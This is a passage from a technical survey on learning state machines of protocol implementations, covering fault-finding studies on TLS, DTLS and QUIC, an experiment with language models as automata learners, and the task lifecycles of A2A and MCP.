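Many of these tests are wasted because most inputs make no sense in most states. During the opening handshake of a network protocol, for example, almost any message outside the handshake leads to an error. In many systems, the server then closes the connection, so every later output is an error too. Kruger and colleagues (2026) adapted L# and conformance testing to systems with such persistent errors. Their learner ends a sequence at the first error, and they proved that this loses no information as long as errors are persistent.

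They also gave the learner a reference, a description of which input sequences lead to errors, so that it could skip those sequences. One experiment used a 115-state model of a component in a chip-making machine. Each method had a budget of a million symbols, counting every input and one extra symbol per query. Within that budget, ordinary L# found 27 states, and the version that stopped at errors found 73. With a perfect reference, the learner found all 115 using 8,368 symbols on average.

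Kruger and colleagues extracted that reference from the known machine, and they say nobody could realistically obtain one for such a system. For TLS, which encrypts web traffic, they wrote a more cautious reference by hand from the public specification. It marked a sequence as an error only if the implementation returned one, and it always reduced the work compared with just stopping at errors. References that ChatGPT wrote from the same specification usually made little difference. The learner used these only as hints, so mistakes in them could not make the result wrong.

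Trusting a bad reference is riskier. When Kruger and colleagues altered four transitions in the perfect TLS references, the learner that relied on them to rule out sequences returned a wrong machine without warning in 56% of runs. With references inferred from random logs, it did so in 87% of runs.

Even the simplest version of this idea, assuming that errors persist, would miss the fault in the open/send machine. The learner would stop at the error after "open, open" and never send the two further messages that expose the fault. A tester who wants to find badly handled errors should be careful about assuming that nothing interesting happens after an error.

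### What the method assumes

L*, L# and the W-method all rely on the same assumptions about the target, some of which are easier to meet than others.

The alphabet must be finite and fixed in advance. Real messages contain names, numbers and free text, so testers use a mapper to translate between them and a small set of abstract inputs. The choice of inputs limits what the learner can find. If *cancel* isn't among them, the learner can't discover how a worker handles a cancel message, however many queries it makes.

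The learner also needs a reliable reset, because every output query starts from the initial state. Restarting a program may not fully reset it if it has left data in a database or on another server. Some methods, such as hW-inference, are designed for machines without a reset. However, Halm (2021) showed in *hW-inference of non Resettable State Machines* that hW-inference does not always terminate, and proposed a modification.

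Replies have to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs after a reset always produce the same outputs. Otherwise, two rows can differ even if they belong to the same state, and one inconsistent reply can add a state that does not exist. Wissmann's version of L# has a stuck state for replies that no Mealy machine could produce. Learning from inconsistent replies requires different methods.

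The target should have few states. A service that numbers its messages without limit and includes the number in each reply has infinitely many states, so every hypothesis has a counterexample and learning never ends. Learning can also fail in practice on finite machines, as it did when ordinary L# was applied to the chip-making component. Frohme and colleagues identify the target's response time as a typical bottleneck. A million inputs would take more than eleven days at one second each.

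Finally, the tests have to be adequate, which for the W-method means that $k$ is large enough. This is the hardest assumption to check, because a conformance test that misses a state gives the same result as one run on a correct hypothesis. By contrast, inconsistent replies often show up when the learner repeats a query, and the hypothesis keeps growing if the target has too many states.

### Language models in the learner's place

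A language model can also be the learner. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) asked six models to identify hidden yes/no automata with two inputs and two to nine states. The models used two tools to make membership and equivalence queries, which an exact teacher answered. Each model tried 80 automata, for 480 runs in total. For each automaton, a model could make at most twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT had needed.

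L* and TTT identified every automaton. On automata with four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 15%, while the three models that ran without a reasoning mode never succeeded. With eight or nine states, no model succeeded in more than 25% of its runs. At this size, the successful runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, took about 45.8% more queries than TTT.

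To diagnose each failed run, Menaged and colleagues applied standard passive learning algorithms to the replies the model had collected. If one of the algorithms could infer the automaton, the model had enough evidence but inferred the wrong automaton from it. Otherwise, its queries had not produced enough evidence. All six models failed in both ways, and the weaker ones failed mostly because of their queries.

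The models also repeated earlier queries and proposed automata that contradicted known replies. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wasted roughly a fifth of its queries in these ways. L* and TTT never make these errors, because they store all replies and build each hypothesis to fit them.

These results probably understate what agents can do now. The experiment used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, discarded their reasoning after each step, and gave them no way to run code. An agent that can run code could call a library such as LearnLib and use L* to choose the queries.

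Gemini 3.1 Pro's approach would also be poorly suited to a real black box. In 92.5% of its runs, it asked more equivalence queries than the automaton had states, which the classic algorithms never do. For the language of all words that contain at least one *b*, it asked three equivalence queries and no membership queries, while L* needed six queries in total and TTT nine. This made Gemini the most efficient of the three by the experiment's count, which treated each equivalence query as a single call because the teacher had the answer. Without such a teacher, each equivalence query would require a full round of conformance testing.

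## What protocol state fuzzing has found in network protocols

In protocol state fuzzing, a learner sends a protocol implementation mostly well-formed messages in orders its developers may never have considered, and builds a Mealy machine from the replies. A person or a program then searches that machine for faults. Ordinary fuzzing, by contrast, usually sends a program large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. De Ruiter and Poll (2015) named protocol state fuzzing in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*.

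Protocol state fuzzing is well suited to security protocols, because accepting a message at the wrong moment can undo their protection. *A messy state of the union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) explains that a TLS implementation may fail to work with other software if its state machine is too strict, and may accept message sequences that break its security if the state machine is too liberal.

TLS begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys. The client sends ClientHello, and the server replies with its own hello and usually a certificate. The client then sends three messages. ClientKeyExchange contributes to the keys, ChangeCipherSpec signals that the client will encrypt from now on, and Finished contains a hash of the whole handshake so far. The server answers with its own ChangeCipherSpec and Finished. To authenticate the client, the server also requests a certificate,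 which the client must send along with CertificateVerify, a signature proving that the client holds the matching private key.

### Learner, mapper and target

The learner works with message names from its alphabet, such as ClientHello or Finished. The target is an ordinary server, often the demonstration program that comes with a library. The mapper sits between them. For each name, it builds a real message, sends it to the server, waits for a reply and passes the reply's name back to the learner.

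A Finished message shows why the mapper takes so much work. Its hash depends on every earlier handshake message and on a secret that the client and server have just agreed on, and the client encrypts the message with keys derived from that secret. These values change with each connection, so a learner that received the real bytes would hardly ever get the same reply twice. The mapper stores the keys, the random numbers and the record of past messages, and passes only message names to the learner. The learner sends Finished and receives ChangeCipherSpec and Finished.

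DTLS is a version of TLS for networks that can lose or reorder messages. Its mapper has to hide more details from the learner, because each handshake message has a sequence number and the client has to return a cookie from the server before the handshake can continue. In *Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* (Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2020), the mapper fills in both. It works like a normal DTLS client, except that the learner chooses the next message.

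The mapper also has a timeout, after which it reports that no reply came. If the timeout is too short, a late reply can look like the answer to the next message, which is one source of inconsistent replies. De Ruiter and Poll needed a timeout of 1.5 seconds for miTLS, a formally verified implementation, but only 0.1 or 0.2 seconds for most of the others.

These hidden details can change the learned machine. If a client starts a new handshake halfway through the old one, the mapper needs a rule for which messages to include in the next hash. The learned machine for one configuration of TinyDTLS, a library for small devices, had 22 states when the DTLS mapper cleared its record at each new ClientHello and after each Finished, and 36 when the mapper kept the old record.

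De Ruiter and Poll had a similar problem with OpenSSL 1.0.1j. OpenSSL restarted its record of handshake messages at every ClientHello, but their mapper did not. In the learned machine, no handshake succeeds after a second ClientHello, because the hashes of the two records no longer match. The learner has inferred a model of the target and the mapper together. As McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn*, nobody can tell from such a machine alone which of the two is at fault.

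### How the alphabet limits the search

A learner can only combine the messages in its alphabet. De Ruiter and Poll included HeartbeatRequest, which normally checks that a connection is still alive. In GnuTLS 3.3.8, sending one during the handshake led to a second set of states alongside the normal ones. The handshake appeared to continue. As in the open/send machine, the problem showed only several messages later, when the handshake failed at Finished. The library had cleared its record of the handshake when the heartbeat arrived, so its hash no longer matched the client's.

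If both sides cleared their records at the same moment, the handshake succeeded, but the hash no longer protected the earlier messages from tampering. The developers fixed this in the next version. The learner reached the extra states only because its alphabet included HeartbeatRequest.

The same heartbeat message could not be used with OpenSSL, which stored heartbeats during the handshake and answered them all afterwards. The number of stored heartbeats could grow without limit, so no finite state machine could describe the behaviour. De Ruiter and Poll removed heartbeats from the alphabet to make learning possible, but this meant that learning could not find any further heartbeat faults in OpenSSL.

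The server's settings also affect which faults a tester finds. Several faults that Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues found in Java's DTLS software appeared only when the server required a client certificate. A tester who ran the server without that requirement would have learned a state machine that didn't show these faults.

The mapper can hide a fault by giving two different replies the same name. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) recorded how each server closed its network connection as well as which messages it sent. At two domains, the server closed the connection without sending a message when an encrypted message had invalid padding (filler that brings a message to the required length), but sent an error message first when the padding was valid and the authentication code was wrong. Attackers can use such a difference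 to work out the contents of encrypted messages. If the mapper had reported both replies as "connection closed", the learner would have treated them as identical.

### Faults in TLS and DTLS

De Ruiter and Poll tested nine TLS implementations, mostly with an alphabet of eight messages. The learned server machines had between 6 and 16 states, and no two implementations behaved alike. Three of the nine had new security flaws, including the GnuTLS heartbeat fault and a flaw in OpenSSL, where an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake made both directions of the connection use the same keys.

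The third was in JSSE, the library that comes with Java. A client could leave out ChangeCipherSpec and still complete the handshake. The server then encrypted its own data but expected the client's data in plain text. The programs on either side had no sign that anything was wrong.

RSA BSAFE for Java had the simplest state machine, with six states and a single path to a successful exchange of data. OpenSSL's machines became smaller over successive versions, from 16 states to 11, 10 and finally 7. De Ruiter and Poll suggest that every unnecessary state in a security protocol deserves a closer look, even if nobody can yet see how to exploit it.

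Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues tested thirteen DTLS implementations and found state machines with 25 states on average, compared with 9 in the earlier TLS study. The largest, from one library, had 66. An unexpected message in DTLS may only have arrived early, so servers have good reason to tolerate it. Many therefore let a handshake continue after an unexpected message or restart halfway through.

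The study found four serious vulnerabilities, the worst again in JSSE. A server that required client authentication would complete the handshake with a client that had sent a certificate but no CertificateVerify. An attacker could log in as anyone whose certificate they had, and certificates are not normally kept secret. The server stored messages that arrived out of order, but it did not check that it had received all the messages it had asked for before completing the handshake. Java's TLS software had the same fault, which Oracle fixed in January 2020.

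The learner never finished its model of JSSE, but the fault was already visible in its hypothesis after two days. An unfinished hypothesis can therefore be enough to find a fault, though it cannot show that a server has none. A tester can confirm the fault by sending the suspicious sequence to the real server.

Scandium, another Java library, had no internal state machine to check the order of messages. After its developers added one, the largest machine learned from Scandium shrank from 45 states to 17, even though the later experiments used less restricted settings. The most serious faults in the study were in the implementations with the largest learned machines. The study covered only thirteen implementations, so this is weak evidence of a general rule, but an unusually large learned machine is a reasonable place for a tester to start looking.

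### QUIC and the public internet

QUIC is a newer protocol that carries a growing share of web traffic and includes TLS's security in its own handshake. In *An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations* (2025), Ang, Pope and colleagues built QUICtester and applied it to 19 implementations, including those of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare. They ran each implementation in up to five handshake configurations and learned 186 models in total.

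They found 55 faults. Of these, 44 were violations of the specification, eight were memory errors that crashed the server, and three were other logic errors. Five of the faults have CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

One of the most serious bugs was in Kwik, which did not track the state of a connection properly. It processed a ClientHello even when the connection already existed, and replaced the existing keys with new ones. An attacker who could observe the start of a connection could use this to take over the connection. Kwik's code for handling ClientHello did not check when the message arrived.

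QUICtester also included timing in its input alphabet by giving each input two versions, one with a short wait before the next message and one with a wait ten times as long. With short waits, the learned machine for a server called Picoquic had 11 states and included a crash, but with long waits it had 9 states and no crash. The server sometimes discarded a set of keys while a message that needed them was still in its queue, then crashed when it tried to send the message again. If the client waited long enough after its first message, the queue emptied before the server discarded the keys.

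All of these targets ran on the researchers' own computers. Maehren and colleagues tried to learn the state machines of TLS servers over the internet. They started with 7,337 domains from programs that pay people to report security flaws. About 5,850 offered TLS, and the learner finished on 1,285. Most of the others exceeded the time limit, apparently largely because of inconsistent replies.

Some of the models revealed faults that had gone unnoticed in deployed products. At 11 domains, all apparently using Citrix NetScaler, the server accepted two ClientHello messages. Both influenced the connection's settings, but the final hash covered only the second. An attacker on the network could therefore add settings to a victim's handshake without the hash revealing it. Many other servers had milder problems. For example, 465 ignored messages they should have rejected, although the study could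 not show that this was exploitable.

### A missing certificate in a learned diagram

Quiche is Cloudflare's QUIC library. In its learned state diagram, each arrow is labeled with a message from the client and the server's reply. The server starts in state s0. If it requires client authentication, a ClientHello moves it to s1, and its reply includes a request for the client's certificate. The correct path from there includes a valid certificate and a signature, and ends with HandshakeDone, the server's confirmation that the handshake is complete.

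Ang and colleagues marked a second path in red, through s0, s1, s4 and s6. From s1 to s4, the client sends a certificate message with no certificate in it. From s4 to s6, it sends Finished and the server replies with HandshakeDone, so an anonymous client passes a check that was supposed to identify it.

The arrow for the empty certificate leads from s1 towards a finished handshake when it should lead to a closed connection. Nothing looks incomplete, because every input has an arrow out of s1. The researchers traced the fault to a configuration error in Quiche's code, which enabled checking of the client's certificate but left out the setting that rejects clients without one. Cloudflare has since fixed it.

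### A gap in the QUIC specification

QUICtester also found a case that the QUIC specification does not cover. The specification requires a client's first packet to contain the start of a handshake, but does not define what a server should do if the packet contains something else, such as a ping, which only checks whether the server is reachable.

Developers had filled this gap in three ways. Some servers dropped the ping or closed the connection. Many created a record of a new connection, replied, and kept the record until it timed out. Microsoft's MsQuic replied without creating a record.

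Ang and colleagues tested whether the difference mattered by having 50,000 clients send each server a single ping. Memory use rose sharply on ten of the 19 servers, and Kwik crashed because it had started two threads for every ping. An attacker could overload such a server without starting a handshake. The researchers proposed that the standard should let servers answer these pings but forbid them to open a connection in response.

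This unhandled state is a gap in the specification. Developers could reasonably claim that any of the three responses complied with the standard. The gap became visible because developers had chosen different responses.

### Reading the diagram

De Ruiter and Poll inspected their learned state machines by eye. They first counted the paths that led to a successful exchange of data, since an extra path might let a client skip a security check. They then looked for unnecessary states and for error messages that did not fit the situation. For example, an error about a wrong authentication code may mean that the server has switched to the wrong keys. They noticed the OpenSSL fault this way.

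The approach requires someone who knows the protocol well, though not a written list of properties. It also becomes difficult as machines grow. For the 66-state machine of PionDTLS, Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues used a script to remove every state from which a handshake could no longer succeed. That left 11 states, which made two irregular handshakes easy to see. Because the script removes dead ends, the reduced diagram would not show a server that gets stuck. Finding one still requires searching the full machine.

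Experts also miss faults in diagrams they have studied closely. In *Automata-Based Automated Detection of State Machine Bugs in Protocol Implementations*, Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) re-examined the models from the DTLS study and an earlier study of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. They found further faults in the same implementations. In some cases, the earlier researchers had described a fault in one server but overlooked it in another.

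### Checking stated properties

In model checking, a program rather than a person searches the learned machine for violations of stated properties. Earlier studies of TCP, SSH and IPsec expressed these properties in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. The 2023 study instead described each kind of fault as a small automaton, which it called a bug pattern.

A pattern for the Quiche fault could have three states, called *unproven*, *proven* and *fault*. It starts in *unproven* and moves to *proven* when the client sends CertificateVerify. If the server sends HandshakeDone while the pattern is still in *unproven*, it moves to *fault*. The program runs the learned machine and the pattern side by side:

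$$(q, b) \;\xrightarrow{\;i\;}\; \bigl(\delta(q, i),\; \beta(b, i, \lambda(q, i))\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is a state of the learned machine, $b$ is a state of the pattern, and $\beta$ gives the pattern's next state from the input $i$ and the server's reply. On the red path, the pairs are (s0, *unproven*), (s1, *unproven*), (s4, *unproven*) and (s6, *fault*). A machine with $n$ states and a pattern with $m$ states form at most $nm$ pairs, so the search always ends and is usually fast.

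Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues then sent each suspicious sequence to the real implementation to filter out errors in the learned model. In tests on SSH and DTLS software, their program found every fault from the two earlier studies, mostly within seconds, plus two new vulnerabilities and many smaller problems.

A program of this kind can find only faults that somebody has described, and that description may miss some cases. Maehren and colleagues criticise the pattern meant to detect a missing CertificateVerify message. It returned to its initial state whenever the server sent a ServerHello, because that message normally starts a new handshake. If a faulty server sent a ServerHello at the wrong moment, this reset would erase the record of the earlier certificate, and the program would not report the missing CertificateVerify.

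One can also describe all permitted message sequences and report any others. In principle, this catches any fault in message order, but checking a single machine can take more than 24 hours, and an obvious fault can hide a subtler one. Maehren and colleagues used a faster method. Their program marks the known correct paths through a learned machine, then reports every transition that leaves those paths without ending the session and every transition that rejoins them. This took about two seconds per machine, but someone still had to investigate whether the reported transitions were dangerous.

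### Comparing implementations

QUICtester compared the learned machines in pairs and extracted the shortest input sequences that led to a difference, so researchers had to examine only the differences instead of reading every diagram. It first compared machines learned from the same server with short and long waits, which revealed the Picoquic crash. It then compared machines learned from different servers.

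According to the 2023 study, many differences may be harmless, but every difference in the QUIC study involved a fault. This may be partly because the QUIC standard is so detailed. A protocol with a looser specification would probably produce more false alarms.

Comparing implementations cannot reveal a fault that all of them share. Ang and colleagues consider such a fault unlikely among 19 implementations, but they found several faults that many of the implementations shared. For example, ten of the 19 servers accepted a handshake packet with the wrong connection identifier. The comparison exposed this because the other servers behaved differently, so a comparison of only those ten would have missed it. Developers can easily make the same mistake if they copy code from one another or misread the same sentence in a standard.

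The result also depends on which parts of the machines the program compares. QUICtester removed the server's replies from the machines before comparing them, leaving only the inputs and the states they led to. Two servers whose machines differed only in their replies would therefore count as equal, even if one of them gave a wrong reply. A reader could still find the wrong reply in the original diagrams, and a model checker could detect it with a suitable property.

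### Speed and the cost of a mapper

Learning can be slow. In the 2015 study, learning a TLS server took between six minutes and just over eight hours. One DTLS model took two and a half days. QUICtester took 29.6 hours on average with short waits, and 76.5 hours when the learner could choose between short and long waits.

De Ruiter and Poll avoided some of this work by not extending a test once the server had closed the connection. For one GnuTLS server, this cut the number of conformance tests from 68,578 to 4,126 and the total time from about four hours to 27 minutes. This rule is safer than Kruger and colleagues' rule of ending a sequence at the first error, because messages sent over a closed connection cannot reach the server. However, it does not help with servers that keep the connection open. RSA BSAFE for C did so after a completed handshake, and it was the target that took over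 eight hours.

Maehren and colleagues stored past replies so that the learner did not have to repeat queries to the server. They also skipped inputs that could have no useful effect, such as an attempt to resume a session that had never existed. In a local test of OpenSSL with their smallest alphabet, learning took more than six hours with only an ordinary store of replies. It took under six minutes when they also skipped the useless inputs and stopped waiting once the expected messages had arrived.

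Building the mapper also takes an expert's time. For QUIC, one researcher needed 30 to 40 hours just to read the specifications and define the alphabet, before writing any code to build the messages. The researchers tried having GPT-4o list the valid handshake messages instead, but it missed 69% of them on average. They considered it the most advanced model at the time, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

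One mapper works for every implementation of a protocol, which helps justify the effort of writing it. Researchers can also often adapt existing software to make one. The QUIC mapper extends an open-source QUIC library, and the DTLS and internet studies both built on TLS-Attacker, a tool for sending arbitrary TLS messages. De Ruiter and Poll argue that every security protocol should come with a mapper so that anyone can test an implementation.

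### Faults inside a message

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, shows another limit. A heartbeat message states the length of its contents, and OpenSSL did not check that number. An attacker could claim a length greater than the real one and make the server return other data from its memory. De Ruiter and Poll included a heartbeat message in their alphabet, but they state that their method would not have found Heartbleed. The fault depends on the length stated inside a message, and the learner varies only the order of messages.

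They see fuzzing individual messages as a complement to learning. A fuzzer could use a learned machine to choose which states to start from. Testers can also add selected malformed messages to the alphabet. QUICtester included 12 kinds of invalid message, and the internet study included 16 inputs with manipulated padding. This works for faults the tester has some reason to suspect, but covering every possible value of every field is impractical because the number of queries grows with the alphabet.

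A fault can also lie so deep in the state machine that learning needs too many queries to reach it. McMahon Stone and colleagues give the example of a small protocol with a backdoor that lets a client in without a password once the client has repeated the opening message about a dozen times. Standard black-box learning needed around 360,000 queries to find it and still had not finished after a million. The backdoor resembles a real flaw in Wi-Fi software that allowed a switch to weaker encryption after three failed steps of the handshake.

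### Looking at memory

Grey-box methods address this problem by observing the program while it runs. StateInspector, built by McMahon Stone and colleagues, does not need the source code. It first takes the program through normal sessions, errors and timeouts several times, saving the program's memory at each step. It then looks for memory locations whose values are always the same after the same inputs but differ between states. These locations probably record how far the protocol has progressed.

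The tool then tries new input sequences and checks those places after each message. If their values differ, it can recognise a new state without searching for a long sequence of inputs that produces a different reply. In the backdoor example, a counter in memory would change with every repeated message, long before the client gained access. The method led to the discovery of a serious vulnerability in a widely used Wi-Fi implementation.

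A program may keep a count of messages in memory for its own statistics, and a learner that treated each value as a new state would never finish. StateInspector therefore checks whether a series of apparently new states repeats the same behaviour, and merges them if it does. It also assumes that a normal session already uses the memory locations it needs. This may not be true of a feature that only an unusual message activates.

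Fuzzers also use information about protocol state. AFLNet builds a rough state machine as it runs and uses it to decide in which state to send altered messages next. *APFuzz* (2026) analyses the source code to identify the variables that hold the protocol state. Such tools can find faults in the handling of message contents that a tool that only learns state machines would miss. However, they need access to the program, and a tester who connects to another company's server sees only its replies.

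## The state machines that A2A and MCP define

A tester who sees only an agent's replies needs to know which replies the protocol allows. A2A's specification defines the allowed replies for tasks that have ended, but it leaves several choices open for tasks in progress, and developers have already handled some of these in different ways.

### The statuses of an A2A task

In A2A 1.0, a task has one of nine statuses.

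| Group | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Active | submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Active | working | The agent is processing the task |
| Interrupted | input-required | The agent needs more information |
| Interrupted | auth-required | The agent needs authorisation, such as a login or a person's approval |
| Terminal | completed | The task finished successfully |
| Terminal | failed | The task ended with an error |
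| Terminal | canceled | The task ended early because of a cancellation |
| Terminal | rejected | The agent decided not to do the task |
| None | unspecified | The status is unknown |

In version 0.2.1 of A2A, from May 2025, the ninth status was called "unknown" and counted as terminal. The example given was an invalid or expired task identifier. In version 1.0, the status is called "unspecified" and is not on the list of terminal statuses, and a request with such an identifier gets an error. It is unclear from version 1.0 whether a client should stop waiting when it receives this status, as it would under the older rule.

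Clients act on tasks through operations. Version 1.0 has eleven, six of which concern tasks directly: Send Message, a streaming version of Send Message, Get Task, List Tasks, Cancel Task and Subscribe to Task, which opens a stream of updates. A client starts a new interaction by sending a message without a task identifier. The agent can either reply to this first message with an ordinary message or open a task.

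The table shows how an agent has to respond to three of these operations. In the specification, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a strong recommendation and "may" a free choice. The last column assumes that the agent supports streaming.

| Status of the task | Send Message | Cancel Task | Subscribe to Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such task | TaskNotFoundError | TaskNotFoundError | TaskNotFoundError |
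| Submitted or working | The agent may accept it | The agent tries to cancel | A stream opens |
| Input-required | The task continues | The agent tries to cancel | A stream opens |
| Auth-required | The agent should accept it | The agent tries to cancel | A stream opens |
| Any terminal status | UnsupportedOperationError | TaskNotCancelableError | UnsupportedOperationError |

The rule in the last row resolves the case where a cancellation and a completion notice cross, which left both machines stuck in the earlier client and worker example. If the task finishes first, the late cancellation gets TaskNotCancelableError. The late cancellation also can't stop the wrong task, because every cancellation identifies its task. These rules cover only the Cancel Task operation, but a client can also ask for a cancellation in the text of a message, and the answer then depends on the model.

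Some named errors cover more than one situation. For example, an agent returns UnsupportedOperationError both when a client subscribes to a finished task and when the agent does not support streaming. The error can include optional details that distinguish the two cases. A mapper that passed on only the error's name would make them look the same to the learner, much as X.25 used one label for both rule violations and harmless collisions.

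Servers may also delete finished tasks. A second request to cancel a task can therefore return TaskNotCancelableError if the server still has a record of the task, or TaskNotFoundError if it doesn't. Both replies are correct. A learner that sends the same inputs twice could get one error before the deletion and the other after it.

An agent must treat a request that names no protocol version as a request for version 0.3. If a mapper left out the version, the learned model would describe how the server behaves under the older rules, provided the server supported them. The mapper would also need the older operation names, since version 1.0 renamed "message/send" to "SendMessage", as the Agentic AI Foundation explains.

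### Status changes without a message

A Mealy machine changes state only when an input arrives, but an A2A task can move from working to completed without new input when the agent finishes. A task in auth-required can also resume without a message from the client, because the agent normally receives the login details or approval through a separate channel.

By default, Send Message hides much of this because it returns only when the task reaches a terminal or interrupted status. Each message gets one reply, as in a Mealy machine, and the client never sees "submitted" or "working" in these replies. A client can instead ask for an immediate reply and follow the task with Get Task, a stream or push notifications. The result of Get Task then depends on how far the agent has got, so two runs with the same requests can produce different results. The QUIC study handled a similar timing problem by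 treating short and long waits as separate inputs.

The specification contradicts itself on this point. Its description of Send Message requires the operation to return immediately, but its description of the setting requires the operation to wait by default. Most developers will probably follow the second passage because it is more detailed, but a developer whose server always returns immediately could cite the first.

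The client and agent can also temporarily hold different statuses for the same task. Streams must deliver updates in order, but push notifications can arrive twice, and a client that loses its connection may miss messages about the task's progress. The specification warns clients not to rely on such messages for critical information. A client can recover by calling Get Task, which returns the current status.

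### Moves that the specification leaves open

The specification lists the statuses but has no table of the permitted moves between them. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data definitions, also has only the list. A tester has to collect the rules from sentences elsewhere.

Some of these sentences are clear. An agent that wants the client to arrange authorisation must move the task to auth-required and must normally explain what it needs. A stream must close once the task reaches a terminal status. A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, an official guide from 2025, adds that nobody can restart a finished task. If a client asks for a picture of a boat and then wants the boat in red, the second request becomes a new task, which can share the first task's context identifier so that the agent can still use the earlier conversation.

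When the client answers a question from the agent, the task continues, but the specification does not define its next status, which could be submitted, working or something else.

An agent may also accept a message for a task it is already working on, but the specification has no specific error for refusing one. One developer might return UnsupportedOperationError, whose general description fits this case. Another might save the message for later, and a third might add it to the model's context at once. This is a gap in the specification, like the one the QUIC study found with pings.

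The specification also leaves open how agents handle repeated messages. If a client gets no reply and resends its message, the agent may use the message identifier to recognise the duplicate, but does not have to. An agent without this check could book the same flight twice and still comply with the specification.

### How developers have filled the gaps

a2akit's *Task Lifecycle* describes a Python library that returns a task to submitted after the client answers a question, because the task joins the queue for processing again. ADK-Rust's *adk-server 1.0.0*, the server code of a library for the Rust language, moves the task straight to working. Corti's *Task lifecycle* documents the same choice for a hosted service with healthcare customers.

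The three also differ in other moves:

| Documented move | a2akit | ADK-Rust | Corti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status after the client answers a question | submitted | working | working |
| Status from which the agent can reject a task | working | submitted | submitted |
| Submitted directly to auth-required | no | no | yes |
| Input-required directly to canceled | no | yes | yes |

These differences don't violate the specification, which does not forbid any of the moves or require a server to offer all of them. It allows an agent to reject a task when creating it or later. An agent that uses ADK-Rust and decides halfway through that it should not continue has to report "failed" instead of "rejected", which gives the client less information. A comment in the code presents its table as section 5.5 of the specification, but in the 1.0 text that section covers the names of data fields, so the table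 is apparently the developers' own reading or comes from a different text.

Even harmless differences could cause trouble between two agents. Suppose a client checked incoming updates against ADK-Rust's table, and a server using a2akit sent a permitted move from input-required to submitted. The client would treat the move as an error, even though neither side had broken the specification. A learner using Send Message's default setting would miss this difference, because both servers would report only the next interrupted or terminal status.

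The documentation of the agent framework PraisonAI omits "rejected" from its list of task statuses. A server can comply with A2A without ever rejecting a task, but a client built only from that list might not handle a rejection from someone else's agent.

One of the documented differences does conflict with the A2A specification, which requires an agent to return equivalent results through every binding it offers. A binding is a message format, such as JSON-RPC or REST. Corti reports "rejected" and "auth-required" through JSON-RPC, but through REST it reports both as "failed", with a message that describes the problem.

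The difference matters little for a rejected task, which has ended either way. But a task in auth-required can still continue once somebody supplies the authorisation, and a client that read only the status would give up on it. If the software matches its documentation, this is a fault that a tester could find by comparing the state machines learned through the two bindings.

Other differences are harder to judge:

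- Corti returns HTTP code 409 when a client tries to cancel a finished task, while the specification's table has 400. The company may have followed an earlier version of that table.
- Corti also closes the stream at auth-required. The specification recommends keeping it open if the authorisation arrives through a separate channel, but this is only a "should".
- In a2akit, the client supplies login details in a follow-up message. Version 0.2.1 of A2A described this procedure. Version 1.0 requires a separate channel unless the parties have agreed otherwise, so the verdict depends on the version that the server declares and on any such agreement.

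Implementations also handle cancellation differently. a2akit lets an agent that receives a cancellation finish the task as "failed", or as "completed" if the developer wants to keep partial results. The specification permits this because it does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* documents a command-line client that shows the final status unchanged if the agent has already finished. The server should return TaskNotCancelableError in that case, but the client may show the user the status instead of the error.

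A learner that records only statuses can also miss a change to a finished task. a2akit blocks any new status once a task has ended, but still lets the server add messages and artifacts. The official guide describes finished tasks as fixed, so that clients can rely on their contents. A client that downloads the result immediately after completion could get an older version than a client that downloads it later.

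### A failure that the server may not save

A documented problem in A2A's official Python library is that a task's status may not reflect an error. One part of the library runs the agent's code and another saves the task's status, with a queue of events between them. If the agent's code raised an error early, the queue could apparently close before the library had saved the failure. In June 2026, *fix* (AXEG0, 2026) proposed a change to resolve this problem, issue 1067. The change writes "failed" without relying on the queue and keeps the client's original message in the task's history.

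A client that called Get Task after such an error might find an outdated status or no task at all. This is a missing handler, in the sense used earlier. The specification is clear that "failed" is the status for a task that ends with an error.

An active learner could easily miss the problem, because it would need a message that makes the agent's code fail early, and no A2A operation does this reliably. The TLS and QUIC studies included some malformed messages in their alphabets, but here the error can come from the developer's own code or from a service the agent depends on. A tester with access to the server could cause the error deliberately, but an outsider would have to wait for it to happen.

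### MCP's sessions and tasks

In the 2025 versions of MCP, a connection began with a handshake. The client sent an "initialize" request with the protocol version and the features it supported, the server replied with its own, and the client confirmed with an "initialized" notification. Normal work, such as calling tools, started after that. After sending the request, the client was supposed to send only pings until the server replied. This rule applied only to the client, so a server did not break the rule by answering an early tool call. A tester who learned the state machine of such a server could therefore find an unexpected path around the handshake but could not call it a violation.

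The November 2025 version of MCP added experimental tasks for requests that take too long to answer immediately. Its rules for these tasks are more explicit than A2A's. An MCP task starts as working and may move to input-required, completed, failed or cancelled. From input-required, it may return to working or move to any of the three final statuses. No other transitions are allowed, so a tester can check each observed transition against this list.

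MCP also requires a task to remain cancelled once the server has accepted the cancellation, even if the underlying work finishes. In the same situation, an A2A agent may report the task as completed. A developer who connects the two protocols has to handle this difference. For example, an A2A agent might cancel an MCP task on behalf of its client and then receive a finished result anyway.

MCP dropped its handshake and sessions in July 2026, but the tools behind a server can still have state, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

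For a learner, the state is now in the arguments of the calls instead of the connection. The mapper would have to store the basket's handle and put it into the next request, much as the DTLS mapper returned the server's cookie. If it opened a new basket for every call, the basket would always be empty. The learned machine might then have a single state, and the learner would miss a fault that appeared only on a second payment for the same basket.

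### A state machine extracted from A2A's text

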